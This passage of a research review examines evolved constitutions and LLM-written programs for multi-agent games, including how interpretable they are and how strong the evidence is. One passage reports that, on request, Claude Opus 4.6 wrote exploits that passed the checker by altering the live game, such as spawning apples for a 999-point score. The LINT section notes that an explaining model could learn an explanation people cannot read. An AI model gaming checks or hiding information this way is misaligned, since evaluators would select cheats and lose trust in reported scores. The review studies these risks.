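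Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. One gave the model only the average reward per agent, while the other added measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. In both cases Gallego told the model to maximise the average reward, so the social measures were only extra information.

These are the average efficiencies (total reward per step) with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, alongside two methods that don't use a language model:

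| Method | Cleanup | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Program revised with reward and social measures | 2.75 | 4.59 |
| Program revised with reward only | 1.79 | 4.58 |
| Optimised prompt (GEPA) | 0.77 | 3.45 |
| First program, without revision | 0.45 | 3.71 |
| Hand-coded collector | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Simple learning program | −0.16 | 0.77 |

The hand-coded collector is a weak baseline because it never cleans the river, and any human expert would have made some agents clean. It also appears to be the program that the prompt gives the model as a working example, so beating it shows that the model improved on its example.

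GEPA is an existing method that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on the results. Here it rewrote the instructions from which Gemini wrote a program. The comparison is therefore between revising a program directly and revising the instructions for writing one. The agents ran code in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would do better with a constitution.

GEPA also received only the reward, so the fair comparison in Cleanup is with the program that scored 1.79. In Gathering, its optimised prompt did worse than the ordinary prompt had done on the first attempt. Three rounds of improvement may have been too few for GEPA to work well.

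### How opposite faults can earn the same reward

Gallego says richer feedback helps in Cleanup because of feedback aliasing, his term for different faults producing the same reward. Suppose one program assigns a single cleaner, and the group averages 100 points per agent because the river fills with waste and apples stop growing. Another program assigns seven cleaners and also averages 100, because only three agents pick apples and each use of the cleaning beam loses the agent a point. The first program needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but a model given only the average score has no basis for choosing between these changes.

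The social measures can distinguish having too few cleaners from having too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few, because agents collect most of their apples early, and equality is low when there are too many, because the cleaners lose points while a few pickers do well. Gallego argues that in Gathering, the reward alone points towards the right correction. Another possible reason for the tie in that game is that Gemini's programs had little room to improve, since the apple timer limits efficiency to about 4.8.

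The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each setting had only three runs, and the results in Cleanup ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with richer feedback and from 1.16 to 2.57 without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was smaller, from 1.14 to 1.37.

The definitions may also have helped. One describes sustainability as whether resources last through the game, which could steer a model toward cleaning even if the numbers had no effect. Showing the definitions without the numbers would test this.

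### What the programs do

The Gathering program written with richer feedback divides the map into territories. It searches outward from all the agents at once, going around walls, and gives each square to the agent that can reach it first. Each agent picks the apples in its own territory. If there are none, it waits where one will return, and it looks elsewhere only if no apples will return in its territory. No agent ever fires its beam.

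A program written with only reward as feedback splits the map into ten vertical strips. It also has rules for shooting other agents, chasing wounded ones and running away. These rules waste moves, since every agent runs the same program and could leave the others alone.

In Cleanup, the program written with richer feedback assigns more cleaners as waste builds up, and sends each one to a spot where its beam will remove the most. The reward-only program lets only four of the ten agents clean. The first starts when waste exceeds 15%, and the others join at 20%, 40% and 45%. This allocation also responds to waste, although Gallego describes it as fixed. Its main weaknesses are the limit of four and that cleaners don't look for a better position before firing.

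All these strategies depend on a full view of the game. Ten agents can agree on their territories without sending messages because each calculates the same map from the same information. An agent that sees only nine squares can't see where most of its teammates are, so it would have to rely on memory, guesses or messages. The programs' success in Cleanup therefore doesn't show that code would outperform a constitution in the grid-world.

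The interface also made cheating possible, because it gave programs the live game rather than a read-only copy. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it wrote five attacks that passed the checker. In one, an agent made apples appear at every step and earned 999 points in a game where it would normally have earned 17. The other agents benefited too, so efficiency and sustainability rose above those of every program that didn't cheat. Someone who looked only at the scores would have picked the cheat as the best policy. Gallego found no cheating in the main experiments, where nobody had asked for exploits.

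### Letting an agent redesign the search

A person still had to choose the prompt, the feedback, the ready-made functions and the number of revisions. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) gives these choices to a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent reads the code that runs the search, edits it, runs the new version and checks how well the resulting program plays. It keeps an edit only if the score rises. It can't change the game or the checker.

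In some runs, the coding agent's goal was efficiency. In others, it was fairness, measured by the total reward of the worst-off agent. These are the average results in Cleanup, with two runs for each redesigned setting:

| Search | Gemini: efficiency | Gemini: worst-off agent | Claude Sonnet: efficiency | Claude Sonnet: worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
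| GEPA, for efficiency | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| GEPA, for fairness | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
| Redesigned for efficiency | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Redesigned for fairness | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

The redesigned searches clearly beat the hand-designed one. They also raised efficiency in a four-agent version of Gathering, from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Claude Sonnet.

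With Gemini, optimizing for fairness barely reduced efficiency. Programs from the efficiency runs kept assigning the same agents to clean, so the worst-off agent lost more than 200 points while the average agent earned 320. The best program from the fairness runs moves each agent to the next of ten roles every 50 steps. Three of the roles are cleaning, so every agent spends 300 of 1,000 steps as a cleaner.

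The coding agent's instructions suggested dividing territory and assigning roles, so it isn't surprising that it found those strategies again. The instructions didn't mention rotation, which appeared in three of the four fairness runs and in none of the efficiency runs. In the fourth fairness run, all the agents cleaned together when waste passed 22% and went back to picking apples when it fell below 8%. But the instructions did define the fairness goal, and a capable model could work out from that definition that permanent cleaners would be a problem.

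Many of the coding agent's useful edits improved the interface, for example by adding functions to count waste and to find the apples in an agent's zone. When it recommended rotation without adding supporting functions, the resulting programs mentioned rotation but failed to carry it out. Similarly, in the robot-swarm comparison, the ready-made modules mattered as much as the search that combined them.

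More information didn't always help. Gallego attributes eight of the coding agent's 46 discarded edits to overly detailed hints and four to excessive feedback. The best feedback is probably the few measures that distinguish between likely faults.

Gallego describes the starting configuration as deliberately weak, so the hand-designed search was a modest baseline. The coding agent also made a dozen rounds of edits, and no human designer was given the same chance. It chose its edits using the same test games that supplied the final scores, which probably inflated those scores. But the average score of all the programs that the Gemini and Claude searches wrote for Cleanup also rose, to between 2.5 and 3.0, so the improvement didn't come only from picking lucky programs.

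The second study's results also make the size of the first study's gains less certain. The hand-designed search uses the richer feedback that averaged 2.75 with Gemini in the first study, but it averaged 1.93 in the second, not much more than reward-only feedback had scored. It scored 1.4 times as high as GEPA, down from 3.6 times. With Claude Sonnet, GEPA scored slightly higher, although it had more rounds to improve its prompt in the second study. Differences this large between studies suggest that three runs per setting were too few to measure the benefit of richer feedback precisely.

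### Programs that compete

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested evolved programs against much stronger human-written rivals, but in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, build up a collection of programs as follows:

1. They start with a single program.
2. They play all the programs in the collection against each other and record the results.
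3. From these results, they calculate an equilibrium mix, which gives each program a probability such that no program in the collection can expect to beat the mix.
4. They show a language model the rules of the game and the programs in the mix, either as code or as a summary, and ask for a program that beats the mix.
5. They test the new program against the mix, revise it if necessary, and add it to the collection.

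Steps 2 to 5 repeat 20 times. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection contains only "always play rock", the model would write something like "always play paper". Once both are in the collection, the next program has to beat paper. Simple programs soon become useless, so the model has to write ones that detect patterns in an opponent's moves.

Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried three ways of writing each new program. The simplest accepts the first attempt. The second revises a losing program up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve to develop many versions in separate populations.

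They then played the results against 43 human-written programs from international rock-paper-scissors competitions. A match has 1,000 rounds, and the scores below are wins minus losses. The aggregate score is the average result minus the loss to the most difficult opponent:

| Method | Average result | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| One revision after another | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
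| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural networks trained by play | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted every round | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

Of the three ways of writing programs, AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss but also the lowest aggregate score. Hennes and colleagues think this is because it is the best at beating the current mix, which consists mostly of strong programs. It therefore produces programs that are hard to beat, but gains little from exploiting weak players. The human-written collection includes many of these, such as one that always plays rock.

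The best single program averaged 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It was the best result from 68 runs, so luck probably helped. Hennes and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included text about strategies for the game.

The last row of the table is the closest to a direct comparison between code and a model that chooses every move. The prompted model won more on average, but its aggregate score was only slightly higher, and it needed 1,000 model calls per match, or 43,000 to play each of the 43 opponents once. The search that revised one version after another needed at most about 220 calls to write all its programs, which can then play any number of matches without further calls. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma is a much smaller model than Gemini and was predicting the opponent's next move rather than following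 written rules.

AlphaEvolve did best in Leduc poker, a small version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. Its aggregate score was 44.9, compared with 34.0 for successive revisions and 20.7 for first attempts. It also scored higher than a near-perfect equilibrium strategy (39.8), which can't lose on average but doesn't adapt to its opponent.

This test had only three opponents: the equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and a player that folds whenever it can. AlphaEvolve's lead came entirely from its matches against the player that always calls. It won 110.3 points per match against that player, while the equilibrium strategy won 62.1. AlphaEvolve did worse than the equilibrium strategy against the other two opponents.

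*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, also keeps a collection of successful programs. A new program can join only after winning 60% of its matches against members of the collection. Between attempts, a language model analyzes the lost matches and suggests corrections. After 20 improvements, the final program won every reported match of a two-player wrestling game. But one of its four opponents moved at random and a model had written the other three with little or no practice, so the program was not tested against an expert human-written one.

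A language model can write strong, adaptable programs for competitive games, but this doesn't show that it can write good rules for a group, because a program skilled at exploiting opponents may be a poor teammate.

### Programs that cooperate

One advantage of code in a cooperative game is that a partner can read it and know exactly what it will do. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a language model one player's source code and ask it to write the best partner program for it. They then keep the new program unchanged while rewriting the first, and continue alternating between the two.

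The method worked almost immediately in three small games where two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. In one of these games, the best pair of actions gives each player 11, while a mismatch can give each of them −30. But in a foraging game where two agents had to collect each piece of food together, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages, so Lin and colleagues kept the best earlier version.

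Programs often have to work with partners whose code they can't read. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can turn on a light without losing points, but the two haven't agreed on what the light means. The first player can also give up 5 points to let the other see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so revealing the animal guarantees them a net gain of 5.

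Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used it to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Programs written by language models had similar trouble when paired with programs from a separate run. Writing a strategy as code doesn't help if each author makes a different arbitrary choice.

Newer models do much better when they can test and revise their programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs for Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and Yokai, a cooperative memory game. The models could practise only with their own programs, but had to aim for good results with unfamiliar ones. On all six Overcooked maps, programs from separate runs of the same model worked together better than agents trained by earlier methods. On one map, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 200 points with the partner they had practised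 with and 196 with an unfamiliar one. Neural networks trained only with copies of themselves scored 172 and 36.

Each player in these games acted on its own observations and memory, so code can coordinate a team without a full view of the game. This makes it more likely that programs would also work in the grid-world, though these games differ from it and most of the successful models are newer than those in the constitution studies. The programs did less well in Hanabi, where the strongest existing methods still outperformed them when all teammates were copies of the same player.

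Written rules can also help models write code. Hayler and colleagues gave separate agents the same general principles for coordination, which improved results for both text agents and code agents. Principles found by automatic search sometimes worked better than hand-written ones. A group could therefore evolve a constitution for the models that write its programs, and still run those programs without a model call at every move.

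Calling a language model may still be worthwhile for occasional difficult decisions. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation* (2026), agents sometimes chose the same goal. With all seven models tested, teams finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner when the model settled these conflicts than when a fixed rule based on the agents' numbers did. However, teams using the two Llama models were still slower than a simple method without a language model. The fixed rule was very basic, and a search might have found a better one.

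## Can people read the rules, and do the rules describe what the agents do?

People can easily read the evolved constitutions, but nobody has tested whether readers can use them to predict what the agents will do. Evidence from the published games is mixed on whether agents follow their rules. Players almost exactly followed the rule to contribute ten tokens, but grid-world agents sent messages that the priority order of their rules should have prevented.

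### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least four properties, and a rule can have one without the others. Each property needs its own test:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| A person can read the rule | Ask readers to restate it and apply it to simple cases |
| A person can predict the next action from it | Ask readers to predict actions in games they haven't seen, and compare them with people who haven't read the rule |
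| The agent acts because of it | Remove the rule and see whether the behaviour changes |
| A person can edit it with the expected effect | Write down the expected effect, then run the game with the edited rule |

For example, if a game didn't let agents leave the grid, a rule telling them to stay on it would be easy to read and would predict their behaviour perfectly, but removing it wouldn't change what they do.

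Kumar and colleagues call their constitution fully interpretable and say that people can inspect, audit and modify it. They support this by printing the rules and three excerpts of agents' reasoning, with comments of their own. Hennes and colleagues asked whether their programs were demonstrably more interpretable than neural networks, and answered by describing how two of the best programs work. Niranjani and colleagues print their constitutions and sort the voted rules by keyword. None of them tested whether readers could understand the rules or programs.

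The best evidence that a constitution can both predict and cause behaviour comes from the public goods game. Players with the rule to contribute ten tokens gave nearly that much, while groups without a constitution gave very little. The same constitution's punishment rule predicted behaviour less well, since players seem to have punished less than it required.

### Rules that mislead a careful reader

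Kumar and colleagues write that someone who reads the rule about reporting rich clusters will understand "exactly when agents will communicate." On its own, the rule predicts a broadcast on almost every fresh wood or stone square, but when it is read with the higher-priority rules, it predicts none. In the one game whose messages the paper prints, agents broadcast on turns 24, 26 and 28. The reading that includes the higher-priority rules is closer to what happened, but neither reading predicts those three messages.

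The rule about avoiding conflict has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues summarise it as "Retaliate if attacked", but the full text allows violence only if someone has attacked the agent in the same turn. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, so an agent can't know about an attack in time to respond. Read literally, the full rule would therefore never lead to retaliation, although the summary suggests that an agent would retaliate on the next turn. The games don't show which version the agents would follow, because agents with these rules never attacked each other.

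The version that Niranjani and colleagues print adds that agents should otherwise "choose REST, MOVE, or communication." Read literally and on its own, this instruction forbids gathering and depositing, yet the agents completed 92% of their projects. The other rules evidently had more influence on the model's choices, as the priority order requires.

Voted rules can also mislead by describing procedures that don't exist. One says that public goods contributions outside 1% to 10% of a player's wealth are adjusted automatically. Similarly, the best-scoring trading constitution exempts traders from elimination if they have averaged at least 80% of their goal over five rounds, but the Overseer still removes the trader furthest behind, even if the exemption should protect it.

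Even apart from the imaginary enforcement, the contribution rule allows such a wide range of contributions that a reader can learn little from it about what players will do. The published score and productivity imply that players in that game contributed about six tokens per round on average, which a reader couldn't have worked out from the rule.

The short summaries attached to voted rules can also be confusing. One summary, "Adjust exemption frequency and soften penalties to promote recovery," describes how an amendment changed the rule rather than what the rule now requires.

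### A program people can read but not predict

Hennes and colleagues' best rock-paper-scissors program came from repeated revision rather than AlphaEvolve. It contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Some look for repeated sequences, some are based on the opponent copying an earlier move, and others model how the opponent is predicting the program's moves. Each predictor has a score, which shrinks by 1.5% every round and rises by one after a correct guess. The program weights each predictor's vote by its score raised to the fifth power, then plays the move that beats the prediction with the highest total weight.

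The mechanism is easy to describe, but its next move is hard for a person to predict. For example, a predictor that is always right would approach a score of 67 in a long match, and one that is right half the time would average about 33. Raising the scores to the fifth power turns this two-to-one ratio into 32 to one, so a perfect predictor would narrowly outvote the other 31 even if they all agreed on a different move. If the best predictor were right only 60% of the time, three that were right half the time could outvote it. A person would have to track all 32 scores for up to 1,000 rounds to know which case applied. A computer can predict the move exactly, except when the program breaks ties at random.

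The program's comments are easier to follow than its code, but not always accurate. One calls a predictor named `meta_imitation` the agent's "most critical expert", but its vote has no special weight. This predictor checks which of five others is doing best, assumes that the opponent uses the same method, and works out what the opponent will play. When `reactive` is doing best, a mistake in the code makes `meta_imitation` look up the last move in the wrong format, so it finds nothing and doesn't vote. Hennes and colleagues describe `meta_imitation` as the program's most advanced component, but they don't report how well the program plays without it.

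Their best poker program has a similar mismatch. According to its opening comment, the whole strategy depends on a "bravery" setting that adapts to the opponent. But the setup code doesn't create this setting, and the function that is supposed to adapt it only records which player the program is. The program instead chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, based on its cards and the opponent's past behaviour. The comment, which may be left over from an earlier version, would mislead a reader who relied on it, even though the code is open to inspection.

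### Does an agent's stated reason explain its action?

Kumar and colleagues quote the reasoning of an agent that cites the Deposit First rule and then deposits its wood. This doesn't show that the rule caused the deposit, because the agent might have deposited the wood anyway. In the longer grid-world, agents without any constitution still completed 62% of their projects, so they must often have deposited what they carried.

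In another excerpt, a Market agent moves towards stone and cites Dynamic Targeting, the rule about pursuing the largest shortfall. Market agents already have to take stone before gems under a different rule, so the agent might have made the same move without Dynamic Targeting. The model writes its reasons after reading a prompt full of named rules, and it may cite one that didn't affect the move.

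The same caution applies when a rule seems to have done harm. Kumar and colleagues blame the honesty rule in the helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) constitution for its agents' constant broadcasting. They may be right, but they didn't run the game without that rule.

A direct test would give the model the same situation many times, with and without the rule. Suppose the agent deposits its wood in 19 of 20 trials with the Deposit First rule and in 18 of 20 without it. The rule would have little effect on that decision, even if the agent cited it every time. If deposits fell to 6 of 20 without the rule, the rule would clearly matter. This test takes 40 model calls, far fewer than a full game.

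### The same rules with a different executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a constitution, or set of written rules, can't be judged separately from the executor that turns it into decisions. They studied preference judgements, not games. Developers train and evaluate chatbots partly with records of which of two answers someone preferred. These records usually don't include the reasons, so researchers look for short lists of principles that would explain the choices.

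A language model usually applies such a list. It reads the principles and the two answers, then picks one of the answers. How much freedom it has depends partly on the prompt. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used one prompt that lets the model fill gaps in the constitution with its knowledge of human preferences, and another that discourages this.

Clifford and colleagues compared this kind of judge with a simple majority vote. In the vote, a model considers each principle separately and marks which answer the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. The answer with more marks wins. They tested both methods on three datasets with six models, and kept the principles the same within each comparison.

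The two executors chose the same answer 73.4% of the time, a little less than halfway from chance (50%) to perfect agreement. After the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote unclear ones, agreement rose to 78.4%. The judge then matched people's actual choices 65.5% of the time, and the vote matched them 64.6% of the time, so two executors can be almost equally accurate and still disagree on more than a fifth of cases.

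How a principle is applied also depends on the model. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same answer about 72% or 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of one model. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore random, but some comes from the models interpreting the same principle differently.

These percentages don't carry over directly to games. The evolved rules are more specific than many principles about good answers, and they come in a priority order, which should increase agreement. But a game has more than two possible actions, and small differences accumulate. If two executors agreed on each move with an independent 95% probability, they would make the same ten moves in a row about 60% of the time. Both constitution studies used a single executor, GPT-OSS-120B, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from that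 of the model.

Someone could measure the difference by writing the seven grid-world rules as a program that follows the priority order strictly, then comparing its choices with the model's in the same situations. The three broadcasts would count as disagreements. If the program took "Do NOT move" literally, any walk to the building site while carrying wood would also count as one.

### Does an edit have the expected effect?

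A short constitution is easy to edit, but predicting the effect of an edit can require reading all of it. Suppose someone wants players in the public goods game to contribute five tokens per round instead of ten. If all six obeyed, each would earn 12.5 tokens per round instead of 15, and the Stability Score would fall from 0.475 to about 0.41.

But changing only the contribution rule would leave in place the rule to punish anyone who gave less than ten tokens. Every player would then have a reason to punish someone each round. If they all did, each would lose an average of four tokens per round, one spent on punishing and three from being punished. They would earn 8.5 tokens per round, less than the 10 they would get by keeping everything and never punishing. The editor would also need to change the rule that has players announce a contribution of ten.

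In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about edits directly, though not in games. Their constitutions list which small changes to a prompt are likely to produce a given result and which are not, rather than telling a model how to behave. The tasks were to make a model's answers shorter than 50 words, make it fail at maths problems, and make an image model produce pictures that didn't match the prompt.

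The first step in learning a constitution was to add, remove or replace single concepts in many prompts and record which edits worked. A language model then read a draft constitution and predicted the result of each edit. An evolutionary search used the wrong predictions to improve the draft. On new examples, predictions based on the final constitutions were correct 67% to 78% of the time for maths, 87% to 97% for answer length and 91% to 92% for images.

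This is much stronger evidence than printing the rules, because the predictions could have been wrong. But the reader was a language model, and the study doesn't report how well it would have predicted without a constitution. Any capable model could probably predict that asking for a brief answer makes it shorter. For answer length, the first draft was already so good that the search didn't improve accuracy for three of the seven models.

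The constitutions also helped a model choose edits that worked. In the version for AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, Kalibhat and colleagues report an average "1.86 times boost" in success. The full results show that this is an average increase of 186%, to nearly three times the original rate. The success rate for making OpenAI's o4-mini fail at maths rose from 10% to 87%, and without that large gain the average increase is 142%. The benefit is still large in most of the maths and answer-length tests.

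### Measuring whether a program can be explained

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed an automatic measure of interpretability called the LINT score. One language model explains a program in plain language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. A second model tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is based on how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, using the best of five attempts.

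They tested the score on programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game where players gather resources, build bases and fight. They also added useless lines that made the programs harder to understand without changing what they did. These are the average shares of situations in which the original and rebuilt programs chose the same action:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
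|---|---|---|---|
| Found by automatic search | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fell as the programs became more cluttered, as a measure of interpretability should. A randomly chosen program from the same search matched the original's actions 73.3% of the time, because different programs often produce the same routine actions. With the most clutter, the score was 0.732, so the explanation was no more useful by this measure than another program picked at random.

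Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with human users the gold standard, because a language model may know more about strategy games than the people who need to understand a program, or less than they do about an unusual programming language. They also advise against using LINT as the goal of a search, because the explaining model could learn to pass on the program in a form people can't understand.

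Their measure checks whether an explanation preserves how a program works, not whether a person can predict its next action. The rock-paper-scissors program might score well, since a page of text could explain its 32 predictors and voting formula. But if the explanation relied on the code's comments, a program rebuilt from it would probably contain a working `meta_imitation` predictor, and comparing the two programs' moves might reveal the mistake in the original. For written constitutions, the rebuilding step would mostly test whether a model can paraphrase a rule, so watching what agents do is more informative.

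### How to test the seven evolved rules

A thorough test of the grid-world constitution would combine rule removal with predictions by readers. The removal part needs nine versions: one with all seven rules, seven that each omit a different rule, and one with no rules. Running each version ten times would take 90 games and cost about $25 to $50 at the rate Kumar and colleagues report.

Before running the games, the researchers should write down which behaviour each rule is supposed to affect. The table gives predictions that follow from the text, not results:

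| Rule removed | What to count | Expected change if the rule matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit First | Turns between gathering and depositing | More |
| Survival Focus | Deposits by each team's lowest contributor | Fewer |
| Gather & Deposit | Missed chances to gather while empty-handed | More |
| Dynamic Targeting | Teammates crowding onto the same square | More |
| Share Resources | Gifts | Fewer, though they are already rare |
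| Report Rich Cluster | Broadcasts | Unclear, because the rule both requests and limits them |
| Conflict Avoidance | Attacks and thefts | More |

Counting agents' actions is more informative than comparing Stability Scores alone, because a rule can change what agents do without changing how much they produce. Small score differences may also be hard to detect. Ten games each with the full constitution and a shortened one could reveal a difference of about 0.01 if the shortened version's scores varied as little as the full version's, but the difference would need to be at least 0.03 if they varied as much as the scores under HHH.

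Removing one rule at a time can miss the effect of rules that overlap. Share Resources also tells agents not to broadcast unless they have found a rich cluster, so removing only Report Rich Cluster would leave a limit on messages in place. The researchers should also remove both rules together. In some games, they should replace each removed rule with neutral text of similar length, to check that any change in results comes from the rule's content rather than a shorter prompt.

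For the prediction part, the researchers would choose turns from recorded games and show readers what the agent could see: its position, its load, the nearby squares and any recent messages. All the readers would get a description of the game, and half would also get the constitution. Each reader would predict whether the agent was about to move, gather, deposit, send a message or do something else.

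The turns need careful selection, because almost everyone will guess correctly if most of them show an agent standing next to the resource it needs. The turn-24 broadcast would be a better choice, because the rules give conflicting impressions of what the agent should do. The set should also include ordinary turns, so that readers don't learn to expect surprises.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers without the rules predict 60 of 100 actions correctly and readers with the rules predict 80. Because language models sample their replies, even perfect readers couldn't predict every action. If the best possible score is 90, the rules raised the score by 20 of a possible 30 points. But if both groups scored 80, the rules didn't help readers predict those actions, however clear the text was.

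The comparison requires turn-by-turn records, because the published totals are hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report averages of 15.3 gathers and 18.3 deposits per agent under the evolved rules. If each gather yields one unit, as they state, agents shouldn't be able to make more successful deposits than gathers. The averages also imply about 202 actions for six agents, but the game allows at most 180. The averages may include failed attempts or leave out agents that the Overseer removed early. Niranjani and colleagues say they have archived every agent's actions for each turn of all their runs, so readers could be tested on the longer game without running it again.

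## How strong is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that one evolved constitution beats a few alternatives in a small simulated world. There is much less evidence that evolutionary search reliably finds such constitutions, because researchers have repeated the games many times but the searches only a few times.

### What has to be repeated?

Ten games under one constitution show how consistently that constitution performs. Games on several maps show whether its performance depends on where the resources are, and games with several language models show whether it depends on the model. Each search produces only one winning constitution, so researchers have to repeat the whole search to learn whether the search itself is reliable.

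Kumar and colleagues report that their winning constitution scored an average of 0.556 over ten games, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a single game's score from the average) of 0.008. The best scores from their five searches ranged from 0.255 to 0.577, with a standard deviation of 0.137, about 17 times as large. Someone who repeated the search could easily end up with a constitution that scores 0.1 lower, even though the published one's score hardly varies between games.

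Only two of the five searches used three islands, as the winning one did. Both beat the one-shot constitution's score of 0.332, but two successes are weak evidence. A method that beats that score only half the time would have a 25% chance of doing so in two searches out of two. Its chance of doing so in ten out of ten would be only about 0.1%, so ten successes would be far more convincing.

The number of searches that beat the one-shot constitution depends on which of the two conflicting scores for search 1 is correct. If it is 0.364, as in the main comparison, four of the five searches did. If it is 0.18, as in the appendix, only three did, and search 1 also did worse than the helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) rules.

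Other studies have repeated different things:

| Study | Searches | Games per result | Models | Tests on something new | Later repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 5, including 2 with three islands | 10 | 1 | None | Same team replayed the winner |
| Niranjani and colleagues | 1 published winner per game | 10 | 1 | New seeds, two new multipliers | Same team reran the public goods comparison |
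| *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* | 1 per setting | 2 or 5 | 1 | None | None known |
| Gallego | 3 per setting | 5 | 2 | None | Same author reran the method |
| Hennes and colleagues | 68 across all settings | 1,000-round matches | 1 | 43 human-written opponents | None known |

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated any of these results. Gallego has released code. Kumar and colleagues promised to release theirs on publication, and *Constitutional Arms Races* makes the same promise, but neither codebase seems to be public yet.

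Claims about how to run a search also need to be tested with repeated searches. In one experiment in *Constitutional Arms Races*, researchers evolved rules for a team whose only goal was to lower another team's score. With two games per candidate, the team's fitness peaked at 0.871 but fell to 0.508 by the end of the search, whereas with five games it ended at 0.825. The researchers' recommendation to use at least five games is sensible, but it is based on one search with five games and two searches with two. They acknowledge that their main results come from single searches.

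Their public goods results are closer to a real repetition. Four searches, with multipliers from 1.2 to 3, all ended with both teams scoring between 0.767 and 0.800. However, nobody can be eliminated in this version of the game, so survival always adds 0.3 and the score can't exceed 0.8. The scores may be similar partly because this limit kept them from going higher.

### Do the first study's numbers add up?

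In the 40-turn grid-world, completing 91% of the projects takes about 273 units of resources, or 257 if gems count for half of the Market's progress, but the printed rules let the agents gather at most 180. The map also starts with at most 93 units, so resources must grow back quickly. The agents' messages suggest that they do, since a stone square with five units on turn 24 had ten on turn 28.

The follow-up by Niranjani and colleagues gives a clue to what is missing. Of its 30 completion figures for the grid-world, 27 are exact multiples of one sixtieth. If the projects still needed 300 units, the totals nearly always rose in steps of five units. The other three figures correspond to 204, 262 and 263 units. If agents had moved one unit at a time, only about six of the 30 figures should have been multiples of one sixtieth. Most likely, one action usually moved five units. At that rate, 273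 units would take only 55 successful gathers.

Larger loads don't explain everything, though. Kumar and colleagues also report how often agents gathered under three of the constitutions, and these counts imply very different loads:

| Constitution | Gathers by six agents | Units needed for reported completion | Units per gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 7 | 78 | 11 |
| HHH | 51 | 90 | 1.8 |
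| Evolved | 92 | 273 | 3.0 |

The figures for the adversarial rules are the hardest to reconcile. Agents under those rules made only about two deposits per game in total, yet the group reportedly completed 26% of its projects. In the search record, completion under the same rules is 2%, or six units, which fits seven gathers of one unit each. The action counts and the final averages may therefore come from different sets of games or different versions of the simulator.

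### How certain is the gap between the constitutions?

Kumar and colleagues compare the evolved and HHH constitutions using Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap. Their published averages and standard deviations give

*t* = (0.556 − 0.249) / √(0.008²/10 + 0.05²/10) ≈ 19.2,

but the paper prints 13.5. It also prints 6.1 for Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap as a multiple of the typical spread within the groups. That figure is the gap divided by the HHH games' standard deviation alone. Using the spread of both groups gives about 8.6. Both mistakes make the result look weaker than it is.

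Comparing the ranges of scores is simpler and doesn't require the standard deviations. The worst of the ten evolved games scored 0.550, and the best of the ten HHH games scored 0.35. If the constitutions were equally good, all ten scores from one would beat all ten from the other only about once in 92,000 comparisons.

It is unclear whether the ten evolved games include two from the search. If they do, the standard deviation must be at least 0.011, not 0.008. The appendix describes ten games for the final validation, which suggests that all ten were new.

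A more important limit is that the paper lists only one random seed, 42, for the grid. If every game used that seed, the ten games differ only in how the language model sampled its replies, so they show that the constitution performs steadily on one map, not on maps in general. The follow-up used ten seeds, which largely fixes this problem.

### Which errors matter?

The missing gathering rule probably doesn't change the ranking, because larger loads would have helped every constitution. But without it, nobody could build the game from the printed rules and reproduce the score of 0.556. These figures come from the February 2026 preprint, so the conference version may correct some of them.

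The two completion figures for the adversarial rules, 2% and 26%, are more worrying. The difference might be chance, since the lower figure comes from only two games. But Kumar and colleagues may also have changed the simulator between the search and the final comparison. This wouldn't affect the comparison if they tested all four constitutions in the new version. If some scores came from the old version, the change could explain part of the gap between constitutions.

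The conflicting figures for messages matter because, if the main text's figures are right, the extra working turns under the evolved rules could explain the whole gain.

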